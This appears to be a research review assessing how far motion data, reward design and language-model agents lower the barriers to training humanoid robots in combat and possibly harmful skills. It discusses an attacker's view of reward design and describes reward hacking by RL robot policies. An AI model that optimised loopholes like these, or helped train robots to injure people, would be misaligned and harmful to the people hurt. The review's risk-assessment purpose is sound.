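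### Seven minutes, on top of a ready-made controller

*HoloBoxing* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a boxing policy trained in seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. The team started with HoloMotion v2, an existing general-purpose whole-body controller, and kept it frozen. The seven minutes exclude training the controller, preparing the motion data, evaluating the policy and searching for good settings. The team compares this with roughly eight hours for another team's combat policy, a figure that also excludes the earlier stages, though the tasks and hardware differ.

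The figure therefore covers only the resources needed to add one more skill after somebody else has built and released the controller, which is the resource-intensive part. For someone who can download such a controller, the figure is still the relevant one for a single training run, but finding the right settings takes many runs.

They also needed little motion data. The original training recordings last 213 seconds in total. Ma and colleagues took all of these from data released by the RoboStriker team and from InterHuman, a dataset of pairs of people interacting. Before learning from reward, the boxing policy learned to imitate movements from six of the recordings, which together last 31 seconds.

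To test whether this imitation step mattered, they trained another policy without it and entered both in a simulated league of six policies. Each policy fought 50 bouts. The one without imitation scored no contacts, while its opponents scored 203 against it. The full seven-minute version scored 76 contacts and won 26 bouts.

The experiment shows that a short period of copying helped a policy that already had a great deal of motion data built into it. The policy without imitation still used the pretrained controller, a component trained on recordings that turned its choices into movement requests, and a style judge, so it wasn't demonstration-free in any of the stricter senses. The result therefore doesn't show that boxing can't be learned without recordings.

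The training was also very short, at less than three hours of simulated practice, and a policy with nothing to copy may need longer. The full method improved a great deal with more training. A 21-minute version scored 327 contacts and won 41 bouts. Ma and colleagues trained each short version only once, so an unlucky random start could explain part of the difference. All the boxing took place in simulation.

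### Boxing without recorded movement

One of the league's other entrants had learned without any motion data. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted to make game characters that a person can control with a few keys. They trained simulated robots on four competitive games, including boxing, for which they used a G1.

Game-Guided Skill Discovery (GGSD) trains two policies together in a game against earlier copies of themselves. The first policy uses the state of the whole game to pick one of six numbered skills. The second uses that number and the robot's body readings to set the joints. The numbers have no meaning at first. Both policies earn reward from the game, which encourages useful behaviour. The second also earns a bonus if another network can tell from the robot's behaviour which skill was active, which keeps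 the skills distinct.

The robot learned to walk, guard and punch. The set of skills varied between training runs, but locomotion and striking kept appearing. The final policy won more than 80 percent of its bouts against each earlier copy tested. People could also use the skills for a task the robot had not been trained to do. After at most five minutes of practice, five participants, two of whom co-wrote the paper, steered the humanoid through a maze by choosing its skills. The average success rate was at least 84 percent on the maze and on each of two similar tasks with a four-legged robot.

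The league in Ma and colleagues' paper allows a rough comparison with boxers that learned from recordings. Its sixth entrant, another cut-down version of HoloBoxing, scored only three contacts.

| Policy | Contacts scored | Contacts taken | Won, lost, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoloBoxing, 21 minutes | 327 | 64 | 41, 3, 6 |
| HoloBoxing, 7 minutes | 76 | 196 | 26, 17, 7 |
| RoboStriker | 337 | 29 | 28, 22, 0 |
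| GGSD (no recordings) | 69 | 155 | 20, 25, 5 |
| HoloBoxing, 7 minutes, no imitation | 0 | 203 | 4, 34, 12 |

GGSD scored nearly as many contacts as the seven-minute version of HoloBoxing and took fewer. It lost seven of their ten direct meetings, but the contacts were close, at 16 to 21. They differed more in balance, as GGSD fell five times and HoloBoxing never did. A long fall loses a bout in this league but only voids the round in the game Rho and colleagues used for training. GGSD also had to fight in another team's simulation without further training. RoboStriker had the same disadvantage, and it lost 22 bouts despite scoring more than ten times as many contacts as it took.

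GGSD therefore counts against the claim that fighting skills need recorded movement. Recordings may still help, since RoboStriker and the longer version of HoloBoxing both scored more than four times as many contacts as GGSD. The training lengths in the two papers imply that GGSD needed nearly ten years of simulated experience, compared with under three hours for the seven-minute policy, not counting the training of its controller. Simulated experience is easy to generate, however, and GGSD's final policy was still improving when training stopped.

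Rho and colleagues adapted their boxing reward from earlier research on simulated athletes. They did not test the boxer on a physical robot. This is an important gap because policies trained without recordings of human motion often move in ways that work in a simulator but may not work on a real machine.

### Evidence from physical robots

Badminton provides the missing hardware test for a fast striking skill, though the robot hits a shuttlecock and not a body. In *Humanoid Whole-Body Badminton via an Annealed Reinforcement Learning Curriculum*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.28-metre humanoid to return shuttles without any recorded movement. Training took 12.4 hours on one consumer graphics card. The physical robot returned 42 of 46 machine-served shuttles, and the other four hit the racket's frame.

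The robot found several elements of good technique on its own. Its legs pushed off about a tenth of a second before a stroke, and in fast strokes its free arm swung the opposite way, which helps with balance. But the engineers taught it footwork before hitting, then gradually withdrew the footwork rewards. When they skipped the footwork stage, training failed completely. A version with less random exploration succeeded only 61 percent of the time in simulation, compared with 94 percent for the full method. The engineers also rewarded a racket position that encourages a more human-like swing. Strictly speaking, the policy was trained without demonstrations, but its training drew on a good deal of human knowledge about how to play.

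The robot almost always used the same forehand-like stroke and could hit the shuttle only within a small range of heights. It also relied on motion-capture cameras to follow the shuttle.

Cui and colleagues measured how much human recordings help, using one robot model and one task. In simulation, a policy trained on the task reward alone returned 79.0 percent of shuttles. Adding an adversarial motion prior raised this to 84.6 percent, and the full method, which builds a controller from human recordings, reached 88.3 percent. This gain in success rate is smaller than in boxing, where the full system's landing rate was nearly five times that of the version without motion data.

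The policies differed more in how they played. The one without motion data never succeeded with a forehand and jumped for about two thirds of its successful returns. The full method used forehands, backhands and jumps in its successful returns, and jumps made up less than a quarter. The policy without motion data also moved much more abruptly and needed more torque on average, which would put more strain on a physical robot. The team ran only the full method on hardware, so it is unknown whether the other policy would have worked there.

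On the physical robot, the full method returned 89.4 percent of shuttles in 20 rallies with human players, with a longest run of 23 returns. This is close to the success rate of Liu and colleagues' robot, which was tested against a serving machine. People hit a wider variety of shots, and Cui and colleagues' robot had to answer them with several strokes. *Learning Human-Like Badminton Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) also starts with recorded strokes, then trains the policy to hit shuttles in places that the recordings don't cover. That system also worked on a physical humanoid, though Cui and colleagues describe its hardware test as limited to single shots in a small area.

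Boxing probably benefits more from recordings than badminton does, because the opponent interferes with learning. A shuttle weighs a few grams and flies the same way whatever the robot does before hitting it. An opponent changes its behaviour and can push the robot over, so a robot that can't yet balance well gets few useful attempts. Controlling an object closely can be difficult to learn for similar reasons, and the soccer policy trained without reference motions never completed a dribble. Recordings seem to be needed more when contact can easily disturb the robot. Robots can learn to walk without them, and can learn badminton without them if a narrow and rough style is good enough. The best boxing results so far all come from systems that use recordings.

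### How weak the barrier is

Needing human motion data is a much smaller obstacle than needing robot demonstrations. *Light-Loco-Parkour* describes human movement as among the easiest behavioural data to collect in quantity, because sources range from motion capture to everyday internet video. Collecting it requires neither a robot nor someone who can operate one. Recordings can also be reused when a new robot model comes out, because software can retarget them.

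The amount of motion data needed is also small. The badminton system used about 30 minutes of video. Cui and colleagues reconstructed the players' movements with software that works from a single camera, so they didn't need a motion-capture studio for this step. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) reports that many recent tracking policies learn from very large public datasets, and presents a method that learns an agile movement from one recording. Ma and colleagues' boxing policy shows that public material can be enough even for fighting. Withholding recordings of combat sports would therefore achieve little, since anyone can film a person or find a video.

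Recordings need preparation. Reconstruction from video and retargeting introduce errors, and *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* notes that large datasets usually take substantial work to clean. Cui and colleagues had to mark the moment of contact in each stroke. In Ma and colleagues' data, a single clip of seated movement caused almost 98 percent of the reconstruction error on one test set because the system was built for upright boxing. Users of a released controller avoid much of this work because its developers have already done it for a broad range of movements.

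Using the data well has been harder than getting it. When the badminton team trained the controller on recorded strokes without varying where and how the racket should meet the shuttle, the system returned 57.0 percent of shuttles in simulation, compared with 79.0 percent using the task reward and no recordings. In boxing, the controller made the policy worse at landing strikes until the policy had practised on an opponent that stood still. Someone with the right recordings can still fail through poor training design, though both teams have published the approach that worked for them.

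## Writing a harmful aim as a reward

Even when an aim is easy to state, the reward function has to compute a score for it from what the simulator contains, mostly positions, speeds, joint angles and contact forces. A soccer goal is easy to detect because the ball crosses a line. No single event defines playing well or fairly, so the engineer has to find a measurable quantity to use as a proxy.

Even a measurable aim may be impossible to learn, because an untrained robot must first earn some reward by chance. The reward should also be hard to earn in ways the engineer doesn't want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) explains that these demands conflict. A reward for completing the task closely fits the engineer's intention but is often too rare to learn from, while a reward that is easy to learn from may teach something else. The same conflict would apply to a harm-directed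 reward.

### Paying only for the result

A robot gets a sparse reward only when it completes the task, for instance one point for scoring a goal and nothing otherwise. Such a reward has few loopholes, but a robot that can't yet walk almost never gets it.

Discounting adds to the problem. Haarnoja and colleagues' full-match reward gave a goal a weight of 1,000 and forward movement a weight of 0.1 for each metre per second. With their discount factor of 0.99 and 40 steps a second, a goal ten seconds away counts for only 18 of its 1,000 points, and a goal 20 seconds away for 0.3. Walking forward indefinitely at 0.57 metres per second, the speed of the physical robot, earns a discounted return of 5.7. A goal within reach therefore dominates the robot's choices, but a distant one has almost no influence, so smaller rewards have to bring the robot close enough to pursue the goal.

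The team tested this by removing some of those smaller rewards. Without the reward for moving forward, the robots never learned to score, even against an opponent lying on the ground. Without the reward for approaching the ball, they learned more slowly at first but ended up slightly better at scoring, though the final policy was slightly worse in full matches. These effects would have been hard to predict without training the robots.

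### Paying for progress

Reward shaping makes early success more likely, but it can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle that has to pass through a row of positions to reach a goal. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the engineer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point every time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

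Poorly designed rewards have produced unintended behaviour in practice. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a soccer example, in which a robot rewarded for getting the ball collects so much reward from touching it that scoring hardly matters.

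Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The added reward $F$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has to be a difference in potential:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ (phi) is a number that the engineer assigns to each state to indicate how promising it is. In soccer, the engineer might give a higher potential to states in which the robot is closer to the ball. The robot then earns points for approaching the ball and loses them again for moving away. If the potential in the bicycle example rises by 3 with each position, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, the same as before shaping.

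The reason this works is that almost everything cancels when the discounted shaping rewards are summed over an attempt of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the attempt is over, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on where the robot started, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and keeps their ranking the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that other kinds of added reward don't guarantee this. Unless the engineer knows more about the environment, these other rewards may make an inferior policy score best.

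In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora shows that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting training with estimates of how valuable each situation is, based on the potential. The engineer is in effect supplying a first guess, which training can correct.

A good first guess requires some idea of what progress looks like. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy, but an engineer who knew that would have little need for training. Distance is a reasonable substitute in a maze, but it is much less obvious what to measure for a skill such as dribbling. The theorem also implies that if the original reward favours the wrong behaviour, the shaped reward will too.

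Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested the method on a simulated humanoid learning to run. They wanted the robot to keep its body upright, at a certain height and with its legs roughly symmetrical. One version of the reward function rewarded these qualities directly at every step, and another rewarded improvements in them, using the potential-based formula. The potential-based version learned only marginally faster. Its main advantage was that it was easier to tune, because the results depended much less on the exact weights. However, discounting the potentials made training unstable, so they set $\gamma$ to 1 in the shaping formula while still discounting the return, which gives up the strict guarantee.

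### The robot that stands still

A robot can also get stuck when its reward ranks the finished behaviours correctly. Suppose a robot earns 0.2 points per step for standing or 1.2 per step for walking, but earns nothing more after a fall. The discount factor is 0.99 and there is no time limit. Standing is perfectly safe, so its return is 0.2 divided by 0.01, or 20. If $p$ is the chance of falling at each step, the return from walking is:

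$$\frac{1.2}{1-0.99\,(1-p)}$$

| Chance of falling per step | Average steps until a fall | Return from walking | Return from standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| 5% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 0% | no fall | 120 | 20 |

A robot that never fell would earn six times as much reward by walking as by standing. But training can only compare standing with the robot's current walking. If the robot falls on one step in ten, trying to walk lowers its reward by 9 points, so training makes it try less often and it gets little of the practice that would reduce its falls. It therefore ends up standing unless its risk of falling drops below about 5 percent.

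Potential-based shaping wouldn't change this comparison, because it adds the same amount to both returns. The engineer could instead reduce the standing reward to 0.1. Standing would then return 10, and even the clumsy walk would be worth continuing. The engineer could also start with a policy that already walks, or with a controller trained on human movement, so the risk of falling is low from the start.

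Rewards for standing are still common, because a robot that falls has little chance to learn anything else. *TDMPBC* (2025) notes that standing and lying on the ground are the only stable states for a humanoid, and that a humanoid that can't get up loses all later reward. Seo and colleagues reward their robots for each step without a fall and end the attempt when any part other than a foot touches the ground. They keep the penalties for things like poor posture low at first, which makes it easier for the robot to explore, and raise them as it stays up for longer.

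Haarnoja and colleagues saw both kinds of failure when they trained soccer robots without first teaching them to get up and to score. Robots rewarded only for goals, and penalised for conceding them, never learned to get up. They rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. When the team added the shaping rewards and a penalty for being on the ground, the robots learned to get up but then stood still. They never learned to walk or score, although moving forward and approaching the ball would have increased their reward.

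The second failure resembles the standing example. The robots avoided the penalty while they were on their feet, and any attempt to walk risked bringing it back. The team itself blames the difficulty of learning both skills at once. The first failure is different because the robots did achieve what the reward measured. Rolling was easier to discover than walking, and once it produced goals, the reward did little to push the robots toward anything harder.

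### Penalties for damage and falls

The physical robots exposed other omissions. Highly dynamic walking and kicking stressed the knees so much that gears broke. The simulator did not model gear damage, so the policy received no penalty for violent movements that scored well. The team added a penalty for high torque at the knees.

The robots also tended to lean forward as they walked. This made them faster in simulation, but a physical robot would often lose its balance and fall, so the team added a reward for staying nearly upright. With both changes, the robots rarely broke their knee gears and still played well.

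Each correction began with a problem on a real robot. Engineers can guess some of these terms from earlier projects, but a new skill puts new loads on the machine. A simulated robot will also repeat a movement that would destroy the real one.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. It calls this a practical daily issue and advises engineers to record real measures of success separately from the reward. Reward hacking comes from the same optimisation that makes reinforcement learning useful, since the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the engineer would approve.

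Even a small omission in a reward can lead a robot to learn unintended behaviour. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) reports several failures in a simulated humanoid, including one in which the robot crept forward when told to stand still. The reward for matching the requested speed was nearly flat around the target, so drifting at 0.2 metres per second still earned 85 percent of the maximum, and small steps probably made it easier to balance. Adding a penalty proportional to speed cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

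In another version, Bora removed the penalty for twisting at the waist, and the robot held its waist at the 45-degree limit for the entire test. This policy earned a higher average reward than a corrected one (27.4 versus 25.7) and led to fewer falls (2.8 percent of cases versus 5.3 percent), so an engineer who looked only at the training statistics would have chosen it.

Bora also tried to teach the robot to lift one leg. Training made the target movement larger whenever the average error across joints and time was low enough. The hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, but the average error was only about 4 degrees because most joints were close to their targets most of the time. The software therefore kept making the target movement larger even though the robot kept both feet on the ground.

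No reward could have produced the movement in this case, because the target pose put the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot, and the robot would have fallen over. Bora tried seven changes to the rewards, the starting conditions and the amount of random exploration, but the robot never stood on one leg. After Bora corrected the pose so that the robot leaned over its supporting leg, playing back the joint movements kept the other foot off the ground. These are one researcher's results from simulation, but the geometry explains them well.

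*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found similar problems in established test tasks. Policies learned from rewards written by language models and were then scored with the benchmark's own reward. For walking and crawling, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark reward. Two co-authors watched recordings of these nine and judged them all unnatural. They also wrote simple programs that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable scores. The opinions of two co-authors are weak evidence that a movement is unnatural, but it takes little judgement to see that the robot rocking in place scored well for walking without doing it.

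The simulator can also contain a loophole. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural networks that predict how a four-legged robot will move, which some researchers use in place of a physics engine. The networks had learned from 10,000 rows of recordings that contained no falls. In the rebuilt single-network simulators, policies fell in no more than 0.2 percent of 512 attempts. In a physics simulator, the same policies fell in all 80 attempts. They had led the robot into situations very different from those in the recordings, where the networks' errors made the policies look better than they were.

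Engineers can prevent some loopholes if they anticipate them. *PhoneBot* (2026), which trained a small humanoid to stand up, kept the reward for a standing pose weak because the robot could otherwise earn it by folding its legs while lying on the floor. The robot received a further bonus only when its height, tilt, pose and speed were all close to those of a stable stand.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected solutions, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. The cases were chosen for being surprising, so they can't show how often reward hacking occurs. They do show that experienced researchers in many fields have failed to anticipate it.

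### Whether an attacker has it easier

Harmful rewards are arguably easier to write than ordinary ones. An ordinary designer wants a robot to do its job without breaking things, alarming people or getting in their way. Researchers call these problems side effects, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists them separately from reward hacking. An attacker doesn't need to avoid them, and so can skip much of the work of making a robot fit for use around people.

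An attacker who cared only about the result might also tolerate some forms of reward hacking, at least in simulation. The rolling soccer robots did score goals, and Bora's twisted robot fell less often than the corrected one.

Harm can occur even without a reward for it. In one of the care tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a policy earned a good benchmark score for scratching a simulated patient's itch while pressing on the arm hard enough to cause a real person severe pain. The score didn't reflect this, although a separate measure of the patient's preferences did. This is evidence that careless rewards can be dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about deliberate harm, because the task already required the robot to touch a patient.

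The published rewards suggest that an attacker would save little training work by ignoring side effects. The full-match reward in the soccer study has eight terms, and only the penalty for interfering with the opponent protects anyone else. The other terms encourage the robot to win, move, stay on the pitch and on its feet, and avoid damaging itself. Seo and colleagues' walking reward has no term for bystanders. Most of the work went into getting the robot to perform the task, and an attacker would still have to do that. The larger saving probably comes after training, because an attacker could skip the tests and precautions that a responsible company needs before it puts a robot near people.

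The evidence is strong that an attacker would still have to solve the basic control problem, because the same physics applies whatever the robot is for. A robot trained to do harm would also have to balance, reach its target and survive contact. If it stood still to avoid falling, it would fail at its task, as the soccer robots did. The broken knee gears came from impacts with the ground and a ball, so even an attacker who doesn't care about wear needs a robot that lasts until the task is finished.

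The aim may be harder to measure for an attacker than for an engineer training robots to play soccer, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. A simulator can determine exactly whether a ball has crossed a line, but injury depends on a person's body, position and reactions, and the simulators used for walking and soccer model none of these. They calculate how objects move and touch, not what happens to living tissue. Adding a simulated person would raise other problems, and no single physical quantity would capture harm well. Even the boxing studies measured contact rather than injury.

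A crude measure of harm might be good enough for someone who doesn't need precision, though the learner would optimise that measure and not the harm its author had in mind. Any mismatch between the two would leave room for reward hacking, and better learning algorithms wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Bora cites research by Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable learners exploit badly specified rewards more, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour.

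An attacker would also have trouble checking the result. The soccer team could watch a robot fall, find a broken gear and correct the reward. An attacker could test balance and walking in the same way, but could not directly test whether a policy harms people without harming someone. Simulation is a poor substitute when the simulated measure is itself in doubt. Recordings may not show whether the policy works either. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the correlation between human ratings of task success and benchmark scores was 0.78 for tabletop manipulation but only 0.36 for the care tasks. The paper attributes the weaker correlation partly to contact forces, which are hard to see on video.

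These difficulties apply mainly to a policy that has to choose harmful actions on its own. They matter much less if a person chooses what the robot does and the policy only controls ordinary movement, since a reward for walking doesn't need to measure harm.

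## Language models that write rewards and training code

Whoever writes the reward faces most of the difficulties described so far. Language models can now write reward code, launch training runs and interpret the results, so someone without the expertise might be able to rely on a model instead. How much this would help with a harmful skill depends on what the person would still have to supply and whether the model would refuse.

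### The loop that Eureka introduced

*Eureka* (2023) introduced the procedure that most later work builds on. A person supplies a description of the task, the program code of the simulated task and a fitness function, which is a separate measure of how well a finished policy does the job. For a running robot, this could be its speed. The rest is automatic:

1. A language model reads the description and the code, and writes several candidate reward functions.
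2. The software trains one policy with each candidate.
3. The fitness function scores the trained policies.
4. The software adds the best candidate to the prompt, along with its score and statistics on how each part of the reward changed during training.
5. The language model writes a new batch, and the loop starts again. At the end, the software returns the reward that scored best in any round.

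Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, give the original configuration as five rounds of 16 candidates, so one search trains 80 policies. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, describe the goal of such a search in a form that can be written as:

$$R^{*}=\arg\max_{R}\;F\bigl(\mathcal{A}(R)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produces from the reward function $R$, and $F$ is the fitness function. The best reward function, $R^{*}$, is the one whose trained policy has the highest fitness. The search adjusts the reward function that the policy is trained to maximize.

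*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of tasks across 29 simulated environments. Without the training statistics, its average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent. Beating the experts was impressive in 2023, but people had already built the simulations and decided how to measure success.

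That decision is the hard part when the aim is harmful. A model can find smaller rewards that help a robot learn to run because the fitness function measures whether the robot ran. Injury has no such measure, and a search over 80 candidates is likely to find rewards that exploit any proxy used in its place.

Newer systems rely less on a numerical measure. In *ROOT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes reward code from a description of the behaviour, and Gemini 3.1 Pro comments on videos of the trained robot. The software then chooses a policy using written assessments of how well each matched the description. The team also tested whether a trot learned in simulation stayed stable on a physical robot. Li and colleagues report that adding visual analysis of video to another system raised its score for following instructions, as judged by a language model, from 0.47 to 0.70 on simulated humanoid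 tasks. Video helps a model judge a gait, but it would be a poor guide to injury because it hardly shows contact forces.

### Rewards for a physical robot

A reward that works in simulation may fail on a real robot. *DrEureka* (2024) therefore used the language model to choose the domain randomisation settings as well as the reward. The software first trains a policy and uses it to estimate suitable ranges for properties such as friction. The model then proposes ranges for the final training.

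Li and colleagues report results for a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. A reward from the original Eureka, with no randomisation and no safety instruction, produced a policy that didn't walk on the real robot. A policy trained with DrEureka's reward reached 1.21 metres per second without randomisation. With randomisation, DrEureka's best policy reached 1.83, compared with 1.32 for the human-designed version. Without the estimate from the first policy, 15 of 16 sets of randomisation ranges led to jerky or unsafe movement. The safety instruction also helped performance, because a simulated robot can score well by overworking its motors.

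DrEureka also trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task for which no ready-made settings existed, so the method can do more than repeat published work. But finding the best policy required testing several on a robot, with people who could handle the robot when a policy moved dangerously.

### More efficient searches

Eureka builds each round on the single best reward so far, so it can miss a design that starts badly but could become better. Gao and colleagues keep all the attempts in a tree instead. Each branch point holds one reward function, the reasoning behind it and the result of training with it. To decide which attempt to develop next, the software calculates a priority:

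$$\text{priority}=\tilde{Q}+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}}+v\right)$$

The first term, $\tilde{Q}$, measures how well this reward and those developed from it have performed. The square root, where $N$ counts visits, is larger for rewards that the search has rarely visited. The last term, $v$, is the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is, which helps early on, when nearly every policy fails. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks over time, so the search explores at first and later concentrates on rewards that have performed well. The language model then revises the chosen reward, for example by changing its weights or borrowing parts from successful rewards elsewhere in the tree.

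Another weakness is that rewriting a whole reward function can destroy a part that worked. To address this, Liu and colleagues' system keeps a collection of named parts and adds them together with different weights. It sets the weights using the language model's assessment and the correlation between each part's reward and the robot's performance during training. If every new version performs much worse than the best so far, the system restores the previous collection.

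Both teams tested their methods on 17 simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks. Gao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods. Liu and colleagues report gains of 25.2 percent for locomotion and 6.6 percent for manipulation over strong alternatives, including Gao and colleagues' method. But each team was evaluating its own method. Li and colleagues note that when *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* re-ran six published methods with equal budgets, most differences between pairs were within the margin of error. Methods have probably improved since Eureka, but by less than the series of record claims suggests.

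### Where model-written rewards fail

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies how rewards written by language models go wrong. Most of its tasks take place in small grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote the rewards, with a single attempt in one condition. In another, software ran up to three short training trials, checked each for warning signs and asked the model to revise the reward. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs.

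| Task | No added reward | One attempt | With revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (larger room) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door, pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| The same with the door blocked | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
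| Find a goal in four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Reach a target with a simulated arm | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

Revision helped most when the task had clear intermediate steps to reward. In the lava and four-room tasks, the agent did best with no added reward, although results on the lava task varied widely between runs. No reward, whatever its source, enabled the agent to solve the version with the blocked door.

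One common mistake was rewarding small steps too heavily. A reward function for the key-and-door task gave 0.02 points for every move forward, and the agent walked in circles collecting them, a simple case of reward hacking. It completed the task only about 5 percent of the time. In other cases the model wrote code that used the simulator incorrectly, for example by confusing the numbers for different actions. A complete description of the simulator's interface eliminated the errors of this kind that an automatic check could detect.

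The feedback contained a good deal of expertise. When the model received only the success rate and average reward, it scored 11.5 percent on the corridor task. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised this to 70.7 percent, and a diagnosis of the particular failure raised it to 86.7 percent, though the difference between the last two results could be due to chance. The researchers had written the list from their own study of failed rewards, but once such knowledge is in a published prompt, people who lack it can benefit from it too. In a further test, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro received this kind of advice from the start, and revision then made no statistically clear difference in any of six comparisons.

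Revision was also less useful for continuous movement. A simulated one-legged hopper scored 472 with revised rewards and 453 with the simulator's standard reward. Training on the standard reward for longer, to match the extra practice that revision involves, raised the score to 882.

There is some evidence from a simulated humanoid as well as from grid worlds. In Li and colleagues' CurricuLLM system, a language model lists easier subtasks and writes a reward for each. The robot's speed was off by 0.46 metres per second on average, close to the 0.41 achieved with a reward designed by a human expert. When the model instead wrote a single reward in one attempt, the error was 1.13.

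### Agents that run the training project

Training a policy also involves installing software, finding bugs and deciding which experiment to try next. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) had Claude do most of this for a simulated four-legged robot. Over more than 70 experiments, Claude edited rewards and terrain, launched runs on four graphics cards and stopped those that were failing. A person chose the broad direction of each phase.

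Much of the work had little to do with rewards. Training runs kept freezing, and the agent tried several explanations before it traced the problem to terrain containing boxes and stairs. It copied four reward terms from openly available code. At first the penalties were too harsh and the robot collapsed immediately, so the agent reduced them. With one of the two learning methods it tried, the robot avoided falling mainly by standing still, much like the robots that avoided walking in the soccer study. With the other, the best policy usually kept the robot up until the time limit and followed the requested speed fairly closely, and the agent reproduced this result five times.

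The average reward rose from about 7 to 116 in the first eight rounds of experiments, but the agent changed the reward function between rounds, so these numbers don't measure improvement on a fixed scale. This single case study, which included no physical tests, shows that an agent can do much of the troubleshooting that training requires when the people using it know what to ask for.

*HARBOR* (2026) comes closest to covering the whole path from a reward to a physical robot. In several simulators, its agents installed the software, built the simulated task, wrote the reward and trained the policy. In one simulator, their rewards performed better than those from Eureka and another automated method. The team then tested policies for all four tasks on real robots. The automation covers the work in simulation, and the team presents the physical tests as a separate check.

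*From Digital to Physical* (2026) describes RoboCoach, an agent that revises how a robot policy is trained and can use results from real attempts to do so. Across four tasks in two laboratories, the average success rate on real robots was 0.68, compared with 0.51 for reference policies with the same budget. The policies were fine-tuned, in some cases only on real data, so this is not an example of learning a skill from reward in simulation alone. No published test seems to show an agent carrying out the whole process without an engineer's help: writing a reward for a new skill, training the policy, running it on hardware and correcting what goes wrong there.

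### Programming a robot instead of training it

Anthropic ran two experiments with a robot dog that tested how well people and models could program an existing robot, so they are not evidence about reward training. In August 2025, eight employees who weren't robotics experts formed two teams, only one of which could use Claude. Their tasks ranged from steering the robot by hand to writing a program that would make it fetch a beach ball. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

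The team with Claude had its largest advantage in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the team without Claude needed a hint from the organisers. There were only two teams, and everyone used Claude in their daily work, so the team without it was working without a familiar tool. Even so, the result suggests that a language model can help newcomers get started with an unfamiliar robot.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reported what Claude Opus 4.7 could do alone, after a researcher connected a laptop to the robot and entered the first prompt. The researcher also approved commands. The model finished four tasks in less than ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the assisted team and 361 for the other team. Across all the tasks in the new test that people had completed, it was about 20 times faster than the better team. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked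 the ball towards the starting point, but didn't have enough control to bring it back.

Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the Project Fetch tasks involved developing a policy for low-level control. The project therefore shows rapid progress in using a robot's existing abilities, but not whether a novice could train new ones. Anthropic had separately tested whether Claude could train a program to control a simulated four-legged robot, and wrote in 2025 that the model couldn't yet do this truly autonomously.

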